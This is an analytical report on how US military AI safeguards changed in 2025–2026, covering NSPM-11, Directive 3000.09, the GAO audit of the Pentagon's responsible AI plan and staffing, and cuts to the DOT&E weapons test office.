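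Two further orders concern vendors. The department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials also had to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. An AI company's limits on military use of its model are also a safeguard, and this order removes them as a matter of policy but leaves the law of war and the Pentagon's own directives unchanged. The written policy does not show whether signed contracts contain the new language.

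Hegseth also ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. That guidance presumably includes the 2022 plan, which part of the senior review depends on.

### What NSPM-11 says

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The last two contain most of its safeguards but cover less than their names suggest.

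Under its assurance pillar, the White House requires that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Testing is mandatory ("shall be implemented"), and its stated purpose is to assure qualities such as confidentiality, reliability and availability. These qualities matter for safety, but a system can have all of them and still misjudge who is a civilian. Under the same pillar, the White House also requires that no company be able to switch off or materially alter a system that troops depend on without the government's approval, so "assurance" partly means protection against vendors.

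The accountability pillar prohibits using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. It then holds commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations are met at every level of command". Those obligations concern speech, bias, privacy and civil liberties. The paragraph does not mention the use of force, so people who cite it as a guarantee of accountability for strikes are misreading it. Commanders' responsibility for strikes comes from the law of war and Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "human oversight" only once, to complain that rival countries neglect it.

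The memorandum also set several tasks with deadlines:

- By 3 September, the Secretary had to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and then review it every year.
- By the same date, the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems had to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. These systems include those used for intelligence and military command.
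- A classified annex was also due that day.
- By 3 October, defense and intelligence officials had to send the White House standard methods for testing national security AI, with publication to follow "where appropriate".

The order on Directive 3000.09 gives few clues about the update's content. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and for consistency with the four pillars. The Pentagon could satisfy this by changing a few definitions or by replacing the senior review. Before there was an updated text to judge, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) of a potentially radical change in the American approach to AI-enabled warfare, while Just Security argued that the directive needed only tighter definitions.

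Outsiders cannot know the whole policy because part of it is in a classified annex. Biden's memorandum and Hegseth's January strategy also have classified annexes, so this one isn't a sign of new secrecy.

### What lapsed in June 2026

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 "and associated guidance". This is the clearest withdrawal of written safeguards since January 2025.

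Some of what disappeared mattered little by April 2025. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) set deadlines of 90 or 180 days for many of its tasks, such as studies of the market for AI talent, and those deadlines had already passed. It also made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for safety testing. Such testing can continue without a presidential order.

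The heavier obligations were in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, which the Biden White House published on the same day. NSPM-11 does not list the "associated guidance" it rescinds, but the framework is the obvious candidate. It had four main parts that bear on the military:

- **Banned uses.** For example, agencies could not use AI to remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.
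- **A condition on strikes.** Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only if they had tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw the estimates.
- **Minimum practices for "high-impact" uses.** These included a risk assessment, realistic testing, an evaluation by people who had not built the system, and continued monitoring.
- **Record-keeping.** Agencies had to draw up a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses.

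Losing the condition on strikes probably matters most for this debate, because the framework covered some of the targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The 2020 ethical principles still call for testing, but in much more general terms.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* defended the change, calling Biden's memorandum outdated and saying it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accused NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC is right at least that written guardrails were removed. NSPM-11 restates some of the limits on surveillance and censorship, but not the condition on casualty estimates or the inventory. The new governance policy, which under NSPM-11 should resemble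 the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, could restore such duties. But NSPM-11 allowed for a gap, because the old guidance lapsed at once and its replacement was not due for 90 days.

The ethical principles, the responsible AI plan and the current Directive 3000.09 survived the rescission. They all predate the October 2024 memorandum, so "associated guidance" can hardly include them. The rescission doesn't show that practice changed in June 2026, because outsiders don't know how fully the Pentagon had carried out the framework's duties.

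### Has an updated Directive 3000.09 appeared?

Apparently, no new version of the policy had been issued by 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline. The official list still showed the 2023 text in mid-August, but that was before the deadline, so the main evidence is the lack of any public report of a new version since then.

That silence is fairly good evidence that the Pentagon has not published an update. It announced the last one in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Trade reporters follow this subject closely, and they were covering much less prominent rules at the time. For instance, Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reported on guidance that took effect on 8 September. Vincent's December article on the Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention a new policy on autonomous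 weapons, though one would have been relevant there.

It is weaker evidence that no update exists. NSPM-11 required the Secretary to "issue" an update but did not require him to publish it. The 2023 version is marked as cleared for public release, but the next one need not be. The official list includes directives that only people with a department certificate can open, and one whose title is classified, so a restricted update might still appear there as a new date. The signs to look for are a date after January 2023 or an entry in the memo column. The prefix may also change from DoDD to DoWD, as it has for other directives issued or amended in 2026.

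If there is no update, the 2023 text remains in force, including the senior review, the exemptions and the waiver, even if an update is overdue. The text's age isn't a problem either. The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had a clause under which it could expire after ten years, but the current version is less than four years old.

Outside observers can't tell from the delay what the Pentagon intends. Officials may be arguing over how much to loosen the rules, or they may just be slow. The missed deadline doesn't prove that the Pentagon has decided to keep the senior review or that the review has lapsed. Meanwhile, officials are working under a text that the president has told them to replace. Some program managers may delay submitting a weapon for review in the hope of easier rules, though no public evidence shows that any have.

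### Which claims the texts can support

Texts can establish that a rule remains, that someone has rescinded it, or that its wording has changed. Applied to claims that people make or might make about military AI, the public documents give these answers:

| Claim | Answer from the public texts |
|---|---|
| The rule on human judgment is still policy | Yes, according to the official list in August 2026, and probably still true in December |
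| Trump has scrapped Biden's rules on military AI | True of the October 2024 memorandum and, almost certainly, its framework, but not of the 2023 directive |
| The Pentagon no longer accepts vendors' limits on lawful uses | Yes, as an order to its staff |
| Hegseth has abolished testing | No. His memo seeks to speed it up, and NSPM-11 requires it |
| Software that supports targeting has fewer written safeguards than in January 2025 | Probably, among public rules, though classified or newer guidance may have filled the gap |

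No policy text can show whether officials held a senior review last year, whether the Barrier Removal Board has waived anything, or whether a reviewer had time to read the test results. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it balances rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary will manipulate autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. The directive requires staff to design and test for enemy interference, and Gallego was asking whether they do so well enough. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

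## The 2026 GAO audit of responsible AI

For report GAO-27-107837, published on 14 October 2026, GAO asked the people responsible for carrying out the Pentagon's AI policies whether this was happening, which the policy texts alone can't show. The audit is probably the best public evidence on how the Pentagon has applied its AI guidance since January 2025. It establishes that the office responsible for that guidance was short of staff and that work on its main plan had stalled, but it is weaker evidence that either problem began under Trump.

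### What GAO set out to learn

In 2024, a Senate committee used its report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill to ask GAO to review how the Pentagon was implementing and overseeing its guidance on responsible AI. The auditors began in September 2024, when Biden was still president, and finished in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a small AI news site. Nobody had asked them to compare administrations, and few of their findings include an earlier figure.

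In most of the audit, "responsible AI" has its older meaning, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. That approach began with the ethical principles of 2020. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary added six "tenets" covering governance, troops' trust in the systems, AI development and buying, requirements for new systems, cooperation with allies and other outsiders, and the workforce. The 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks, called "lines of effort", and assigned each to a named office. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) described the plan as a long-awaited 47-page document that applied the principles to a system's design, development and use.

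GAO interviewed officials, examined CDAO's records and surveyed ten organisations about one AI project each. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps; Special Operations Command and Cyber Command; and three agencies that deal with military intelligence, maps and imagery, and weapons of mass destruction. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, and some were meant to process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions.

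The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO updated its project descriptions until March 2026, but the survey answers predate Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, so they can't show how it affected these projects, although many readers saw the two covered together in the news.

### A plan stuck at 35 tasks

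GAO found in CDAO's documents that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026. That leaves 35 finished, or 54.7 percent. The Pentagon had set itself targets for this percentage in the Department of Defense's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Plan* (2024), to be met by the end of each fiscal year on 30 September:

| Deadline | Target | Finished tasks needed | Finished tasks on record |
|---|---|---|---|
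| September 2024 | 56% | 36 | 35 |
| September 2025 | 76% | 49 | No more than 35, judging by the April 2026 count |
| September 2026 | 84% | 54 | 35 in April 2026 |

Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) made the same comparison and put the April figure about 21 percentage points below the 2025 target and 29 below the 2026 target. It noted that the 2026 deadline was still some months away. To meet that target, the Pentagon would have had to finish another 19 tasks, more than half as many as it had finished in nearly four years.

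The figure for 2024 comes from the Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025), which staff completed in the last weeks of Biden's term. It gives a result of 54.69 percent, or 35 out of 64, and calls the target "essentially met". Officials named one unfinished task, about a board of advisers for CDAO, which they had held back for review because CDAO's leaders and requirements had changed. Finishing it would have brought the total to 36, or 56.25 percent, so this task probably accounts for the whole shortfall.

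The number of finished tasks was therefore the same in April 2026 as it had been 18 months earlier. There are several possible reasons.

One possible explanation for why the Pentagon finished none of the tasks in fiscal 2025 is that it had done the easy ones first. The Department of Defense warned in the plan that many of the tasks were "complex, cross-cutting" and involved several outside parties. But the officials who set the targets knew this and still expected to finish about 13 more that year. Difficulty could explain why they finished fewer than that, but it is a poor explanation for why they finished none.

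Alternatively, people may have kept working without updating the list. In that case, outsiders don't know how many tasks are finished, and CDAO isn't tracking the plan as it is supposed to.

Or the work may have stopped. For fiscal 2025, the Pentagon planned to add features to its responsible AI toolkit, build another toolkit for people who buy AI, and get better reports from the officials who lead this work in each service and agency. If any of that went ahead, it didn't finish a task on the list.

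It isn't clear which offices lead the remaining 29 tasks. In the 2024 report, CDAO said the target was met because the Responsible AI Division and its partners had completed all the tasks they led. If this means every task they led in the plan, and not only the ones due that year, then other offices lead the remaining tasks, and hiring more people for the division would help only indirectly.

The 84 percent target may also have lapsed, because the Department of War has since issued a strategic plan for fiscal 2026 to 2030 that may contain new measures.

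### Why a count of finished tasks says little about fielded systems

By September 2024 the Pentagon had added its AI principles to an internal planning document, set up a "community of interest" for people who work on responsible AI, and started trials of the toolkit. These are reasonable steps, but none of them tests a weapon or a targeting tool. The plan's outputs were expected to "offer tools and guidance" that the services and agencies would then use. The count also gives every task the same weight, so an advisory board counts as much as a testing method.

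The toolkit is finished, but it has not reached everyone who needs it. CDAO released it in November 2023 as an online platform for checking AI projects against the ethical principles, and ExecutiveGov's *CDAO introduces toolkit for AI ethical compliance* (2023) called it a key product of the plan. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO in its survey that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force said companies would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models, which limits the use of a checklist that asks where training data came from.

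The count can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. A service might test its systems thoroughly under its own rules, or under Directive 3000.09, while several of its tasks in the 2022 plan remain open. So the 29 unfinished tasks, 45 percent of the total, don't measure the share of fielded systems that are unsafe.

The Pentagon could publish better measures based on the AI systems themselves, such as the share of deployed systems tested in realistic conditions or the number of faults that monitoring has revealed and engineers have fixed. GAO found that CDAO had no metrics of this kind. CDAO tracked whether people finished tasks but, as Bureaucracy Times reports, had not developed any way to measure how well the Pentagon was implementing responsible AI.

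GAO closed its 2022 recommendation on performance indicators after the Pentagon promised to develop them, but by 2026 the Pentagon had still not done so, at least for responsible AI.

The state of the plan matters more directly for autonomous weapons, because the plan is one of the standards in the senior review. Officials cannot check a weapon against guidance that an unfinished task was supposed to produce.

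### What the ten projects show

The survey is the part of the audit that comes closest to real systems. Its main results, as EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny report them, were:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six officials said their office had identified some, and four said it had not |
| Monitoring after deployment | Seven said that it would be continuous, and three did not know |
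| Requirements | Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets |
| Oversight bodies | Nine organisations had set some up in their guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven organisations had taken steps to set some up in their guidance |

NPR's Eisner reported that six of the ten officials had "identified risk(s)" in using their projects in operations. Careful teams find risks early, so this does not by itself show that the six projects are dangerous. The four offices that had found no risks are at least as worrying, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked for them.

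The missing requirements are more serious. Engineers build what the requirements specify, and testers check the result against them. If nobody has written a requirement for monitoring, for example, the contractor has no reason to provide it, and the testers may not notice its absence. But a requirement can serve the same purpose as a tenet without anyone having connected the two. A requirement that software recognise tanks correctly 95 percent of the time is about reliability, even if the official who answered the survey did not see it that way.

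The three "don't know" answers came from people involved in building the systems, which suggests that monitoring was not a prominent part of those projects, though the systems may still be monitored.

GAO's results on oversight bodies are about guidance, so they are evidence of written policy. Nine organisations had at least started to provide for such bodies in their guidance. The results do not show whether the bodies meet or have ever changed a project.

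In all these cases, officials were describing their own work. That makes their unfavourable answers more credible than their favourable ones, since officials seldom invent shortcomings in their own projects. They told GAO that more access to experts on responsible AI would help them, so they may have had a reason to stress problems that showed this need. But that is unlikely to have led an official to claim ignorance about monitoring.

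#### Did the projects break a rule?

"Non-compliance" slightly overstates these results. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review at GAO, told Eisner that some of the projects were at an early stage and that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, "so it's not a department instruction". The Pentagon had signalled that staff should implement them but had not made them strict rules.

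The 2022 plan is firmer about the 2020 ethical principles, stating that all parts of the department "must ensure" that their AI is in line with them. A critic who wants to show a breach would therefore do better to look for a project that violates one of these principles, for instance because nobody could switch the system off. The published survey results do not identify such a project.

The audit suggests that compliance with the Pentagon's guidance was patchy in the summer of 2025. Officials write requirements early in a project, so they probably wrote many of these, or neglected to, while Biden was president.

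#### Why ten projects can't stand for 378

GAO calls its survey "nongeneralizable", so the ten answers can't be used to estimate a figure for the whole Pentagon. They don't show, for example, that 40 percent of military AI projects ignore the tenets.

Even a random sample of ten would be too small for that. If four out of ten randomly chosen projects lacked matching requirements, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). GAO's sample wasn't random, so this calculation doesn't apply and the real uncertainty is larger. CDAO officials also told GAO that the total number of AI uses was probably higher than the 378 they had on record.

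Taking one project from each organisation also gives the Army no more weight than the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which presumably has far fewer AI projects. The survey left out most of the Pentagon's 45 major components, including nine of its 11 combatant commands. It did not cover Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, or Indo-Pacific Command, which is building "targeting agents" with CDAO.

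A sample like this is good for showing that something happens at all. Four of its cases contradict the claim that every AI project in the Pentagon had requirements based on the tenets. Before the audit, an official could have made that claim to Congress, and no outsider could have contradicted it.

### Three people in ten posts

CDAO's Responsible AI Division writes guidance, runs the toolkit and helps the services apply both. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including posts for an AI ethicist and specialists such as systems engineers. CDAO officials told GAO that three of the ten were filled in February 2026, and that they were unlikely to fill the rest or add staff while CDAO was restructuring.

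The figure comes from the office's own officials, not from a count by the auditors. It is still believable, because it doesn't make the officials look good and they weren't using it to ask for more people. GAO did not name the vacant posts, so outsiders can't tell whether the division still has an ethicist or anyone who knows how to test a machine learning system.

Three people is very few for a department this size. The division does not review every project, so it exaggerates the problem to say that each person has 126 of the 378 known AI uses to cover, compared with 38 each for a full staff of ten. The services and agencies carry out most of the plan, and one of the first tasks they completed was to appoint or hire their own leads for responsible AI. It would be just as important to know how many of those leads remain and how much time they have for the job.

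The division's work may have moved to two other branches, but CDAO officials mostly described what those branches planned to do. The Policy Branch uses "sandboxes", in which several agencies check AI projects against existing policy to find gaps and risks. The Capabilities and Development Branch is to collect lessons from across the department. Project officials in the survey were asking for more expertise on responsible AI, which suggests that they didn't have enough.

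The audit therefore gives good evidence of a shortage in February 2026 but much less evidence of a decline, because no earlier count of filled posts appears to be public. If CDAO had filled all ten posts by the end of 2024 and then lost seven people, that would be among the clearest examples of erosion in this debate. But it may only ever have hired three or four, in which case the division was weak under Biden as well. The 2023 memo doesn't help to choose between these histories because it shows only how many people the division could hire.

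Some indirect evidence suggests that the division once had more capacity. In fiscal 2024, the division and its partners finished all the tasks they led, or at least all those due that year, and had ambitious plans for the next. After that, the count of finished tasks stopped rising. A loss of staff in 2025 would explain this better than the division always having had three people, but so would a change of priorities with the same staff.

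### The council and the move of August 2025

The 2022 plan depends on cooperation between offices that have no authority over each other. Its main forum for cooperation is the Responsible AI Working Council, a permanent group set up in May 2021 with representatives from the Joint Staff, the military departments and the Pentagon's privacy office. GAO reports that CDAO officials "acknowledged that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025".

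They blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. Judging by those descriptions, other safety work took priority over the council, more because the same few people could not do both than because of their attitude.

Officials from four organisations told GAO that they had run into problems during the pause that more collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the 2022 plan. The Air Force, which was building its own oversight system, found it hard to learn how others had built theirs. The council was supposed to prevent difficulties of this kind, though they don't show that an unsafe system reached the field.

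In August 2025, the month the council started meeting again, the Pentagon moved CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. CDAO had combined four earlier organisations in 2022 (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024), and until the move its chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, said reporting directly was meant to create an "empowered" CDAO, according to a Congressional Research Service paper on the realignment.

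The direct reporting line mattered because the Deputy Secretary can give orders to the whole department. If the Navy ignored its tasks in the 2022 plan, CDAO's chief could complain directly to someone who could settle the matter. Now the complaint has to go through an under secretary who oversees many other programs. Some analysts warned at the time that the move could lead to the Pentagon's work on AI being neglected.

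In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), CDAO's acting second-in-command, Andrew Mapes, called the new structure "a great opportunity for us to move much more quickly". He was talking about delivering AI to the troops, and an office can get faster at that while it neglects its guidance, so he and the worried analysts do not necessarily disagree about safeguards.

According to GAO, officials gave the restructuring as their reason for not filling the vacant posts. The restructuring also delayed the charter on responsibilities for AI. But it doesn't explain when the posts became vacant, and it can't explain the council's long pause, because the council stopped meeting while CDAO still reported directly to the Deputy Secretary and resumed just as CDAO was losing that reporting line. GAO had been conducting its audit for almost a year by then, and its questions may have done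 more than the restructuring to get the council meeting again.

### How far this supports the erosion claim

The critics' best evidence is the plan's completion record, the only one of the main figures with a true baseline. The Pentagon finished 35 tasks in the 27 months from June 2022 to September 2024 and, as far as its records show, none in the following 18 months. Trump was president for about 15 of those 18 months. The stall may have begun under Biden, together with the council's pause, but an incoming administration that wanted the plan to succeed had more than a year to restart it.

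The plan stalled, but strictly speaking no safeguard eroded, because the 35 finished tasks remained finished. Officials could fairly say that no tool or piece of guidance had disappeared. On an undated page of its website, CDAO still directs staff to the 2022 plan and the toolkit, and asks whether they are "effectively leveraging" the toolkit.

Critics reply that the Pentagon expanded its use of AI between those two counts. It launched GenAI.mil to its whole workforce, began building networks of agents, and told its staff to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Guidance that was half finished in 2024 had to cover far more by 2026, including kinds of software hardly considered when it was drafted. The critics conclude that the safeguards got weaker relative to what they had to cover, even if nobody removed one. That seems right as a judgment about capacity, although it rests on what we know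 about the growth of AI in the Pentagon and not on anything GAO measured.

The other findings are harder to use. The staffing figure has no baseline. The council's pause began under Trump's predecessor, and a fair critic would have to mention that Trump's Pentagon restarted the council. The survey of projects was done only once, within the first seven months of the new term.

The audit also offers only limited support to people who defend the Pentagon's record. It found a working council and written guidance that most project teams had at least begun to apply. But it provides no evidence that the three people remaining in the division were enough, and the Pentagon did not argue that they were.

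### The recommendations and the Pentagon's reply

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter that defines its members' roles and how often they meet, since without one the council "is at risk of lapsing again". It also recommended that CDAO address the division's workforce needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email.

GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The Pentagon had only partly agreed with the workforce recommendations when GAO first made them. Auditors normally address the agency itself, so the appeal to Congress suggests that GAO doubts the Pentagon will act without pressure.

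On 22 October a GAO representative confirmed to NPR that the Pentagon had not yet carried out the two new recommendations. This means little, since the report had come out only eight days earlier. It is more telling that the Pentagon didn't reply when NPR asked for a timeline, and that its officials had told GAO they did not expect to hire.

The charter should be easy to produce, and readers will be able to tell fairly soon whether it exists. The staffing recommendation leaves CDAO more options, since officials could satisfy it by hiring seven people, moving the work to another branch, or deciding that the division needs fewer posts. Cutting the authorised number from ten to three would eliminate the vacancies without any hiring. The number of people working in the division and what they can do are therefore more informative than the share of posts filled.

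## Staffing and workload at the weapons test office

The staffing evidence is much better for DOT&E, the weapons test office, than for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, because GAO has figures from before and after Hegseth's cuts of May 2025. Those figures leave little doubt that the office now has less capacity. It is harder to tell what that means for AI, because DOT&E mostly oversees ships, aircraft, missiles and ordinary software.

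### What the office does

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles failed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, failed its tests. The military services run their own operational tests, while DOT&E approves the plans, observes tests and reports the results to the Secretary and Congress. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that manufacturers may not take part in these tests and that full production can't begin until Congress has DOT&E's report. The office can't veto a weapon, though, and the Secretary can go ahead with one after a bad report, as happened with the F-35 fighter.

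Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, called DOT&E "an honest broker" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. His praise is somewhat more credible because the office used to report faults in his own programs.

DOT&E publishes a list of the programs it oversees. The law requires the list to include the most expensive programs, and the director can add others. Under the criteria in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a cheaper program can qualify if Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in it, or if it matters enough in combat. A service needs DOT&E's approval for a listed program's test plans. Once a program leaves the list, the service can test it without that approval.

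### What it had done about AI

By 2023 DOT&E had a chief learning and artificial intelligence officer, Kristen Alexander, who was briefing industry on its plans for testing AI. Alexander also co-sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a study of how to test systems that keep changing after they enter service. Most of the other sponsors came from DOT&E's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The directorate's acting head and DOT&E's software and AI adviser sponsored the follow-up, Freeman and Kerr's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024).

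The office's main achievement in this field is the *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), a set of binding Department of Defense rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024, six weeks before Biden left office. Its central requirement is that developers and testers use four separate sets of data. Developers train a model on the first, tune it on the second and check it on the third, which they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set that the developers never see. It must include unfamiliar situations and faulty inputs, so that a model can't pass by having memorized the answers.

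Testers must also check whether operators can predict what the system will do, notice when it goes wrong and react in time. They have to evaluate the system against the five ethical principles of 2020, try to fool it or corrupt its data, and plan for more tests if the model changes after fielding. For weapons under Directive 3000.09, officials need this kind of evidence in the second senior review.

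The manual does not apply to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. DOT&E promised to add them when methods for testing them had matured. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) described testing methods even for simpler AI as still evolving. In January 2025, four months before the cuts, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that, according to DOT&E's own annual report, testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI.

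### The order and the case for it

Hegseth's Department of Defense memorandum of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, limited the office to 30 civilians, with no more than one senior executive, and 15 military staff. It also ended all contractor support within seven days. After 60 days the office could ask for some contractors back, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

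Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. An internal study had recommended the figure of 30. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. In a video quoted by DefenseScoop, he said the aim was that "warfighters get what they need faster".

The argument for reducing test oversight is serious. Testing takes time, and people can also die because a weapon arrives years late. In a November 2025 speech quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept more problems in weapons programs so that troops spend less time fighting without the weapons. That same month, he ordered the department to reduce test oversight.

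GAO's December 2025 report on test policy partly supports him. GAO found that traditional testing helps troops understand a weapon's limits but does little to speed up delivery, because testers come in late and react to a finished design. But GAO blamed many delays on programs that had been too optimistic from the start, and found that testing only revealed the problem. It recommended involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development, which would probably take more of the testers' time. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of the 13, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

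The same letter asked Hegseth for the studies behind the staffing figure and the savings. Without them, outsiders can't check whether 30 people were enough. The Pentagon has since given the office 15 more posts, which suggests that 30 were too few. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing its workforce and workload at Congress's request.

### How many posts were there?

The audit that GAO published on 30 June 2026, numbered GAO-26-108859, puts the cut at 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, or 76 percent. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, still 64 percent below the start. But the table by office in GAO's report adds up to only 89 posts for May 2025. The row for the other 37 is a subtraction:

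| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not in GAO's table | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The missing posts most likely belonged to units that no longer exist. Military Times reports that the reorganisation abolished two directorates. One covered networks, space and missile defense, and the other, which had sponsored the AI research, covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. How the missing posts were divided between them is uncertain. GAO's table lists 14 space posts for May 2025, but DOT&E created its space and strategic warfare area only in the reorganisation, so that row may already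 include some posts from the first directorate. No row obviously matches the second. Starting from 89 therefore gives a cut of about half by January 2026, but probably leaves out the unit that did most of the thinking about AI.

Press reports give two other baselines. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 106 filled posts at the time of the order. A defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people, including 82 civilians. The official may have left out staff on loan from the services, whom Hegseth's memo sent back, but this is a guess. Measured from 94 people, the new limit is a cut of just over half, which is why early reports made the cut sound milder than later ones did.

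Sources also differ on when the office had 45 posts. Military Times says it did by September 2025, while GAO's own table, the safer source, lists that figure under January 2026.

### Programs per post

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 35 percent. It had held between 237 and 266 programs in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024.

There were 2.1 programs for each post before the cut (265 / 126) and 3.8 in January 2026 (173 / 45). This is an increase of 83 percent, though the exact figure means little.

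First, many of the posts are not for overseeing weapons programs. The front office is the clearest case, and GAO's figures also include administrative staff. Restricting the count to the four warfare areas changes the result considerably, and so does the treatment of the 37 missing posts:

| Posts counted | Programs per post before | Programs per post, January 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 2.1 | 3.8 | 83% |
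| Air, naval, space and land areas | 4.3 | 6.2 | 45% |
| The same, plus the 37 missing posts before the cut | 2.7 | 6.2 | 131% |

The ratio of programs to posts rises in every version, so the workload per post almost certainly grew. The workload was probably heaviest in the summer of 2025. POGO dates the shortened list to early August, so for about two months before that the office had 30 posts for a list of roughly the old length, or nearly nine programs per post.

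The ratio also leaves out contractors, who may have mattered more than the civil servants. The promised saving of $300 million works out to about $3 million for each of the 96 abolished posts, far more than any civil servant costs, so most of it must come from contracts and other spending. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation, supplied much of the office's analysis and managed its test data. CBS News reported that IDA's president told staff the Pentagon had terminated "all IDA tasks" for DOT&E. The ratio leaves out military staff too, whose number may have risen from 12 to 15.

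Programs differ in size. The F-35 takes far more work than a chemical detector, and merging two entries on the list reduces the number of programs but not the work. Authorised posts may also be vacant. Before the cut, 106 people were in post, which gives a ratio of 2.5 programs per person. The number in post in January 2026 may have been lower than 45.

### Why programs left the list

A shorter list could reflect less oversight or only the removal of outdated entries. GAO found that programs left the list because they had finished testing, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight.

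The Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb, left the list after working as intended against Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. Few people would object to that removal, but the removal of the AVCAD, a new chemical weapons detector, is more doubtful. DOT&E dropped it in July 2025 because its development had "stabilized". Yet the annual report also states that the program had not finished retesting its upgrades and that DOT&E could not yet evaluate the detector accurately.

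The total also leaves out partial removals, because a program can lose one kind of testing and stay on the list for the other. POGO found that the number of programs marked for operational testing fell 39 percent, from 251 to 152. The Army's new XM7 rifle, for example, lost its operational testing but stayed on the list for live-fire testing, which measures how well a weapon kills or survives. POGO points out that an earlier DOT&E report had found the rifle, with its computerised sight, unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

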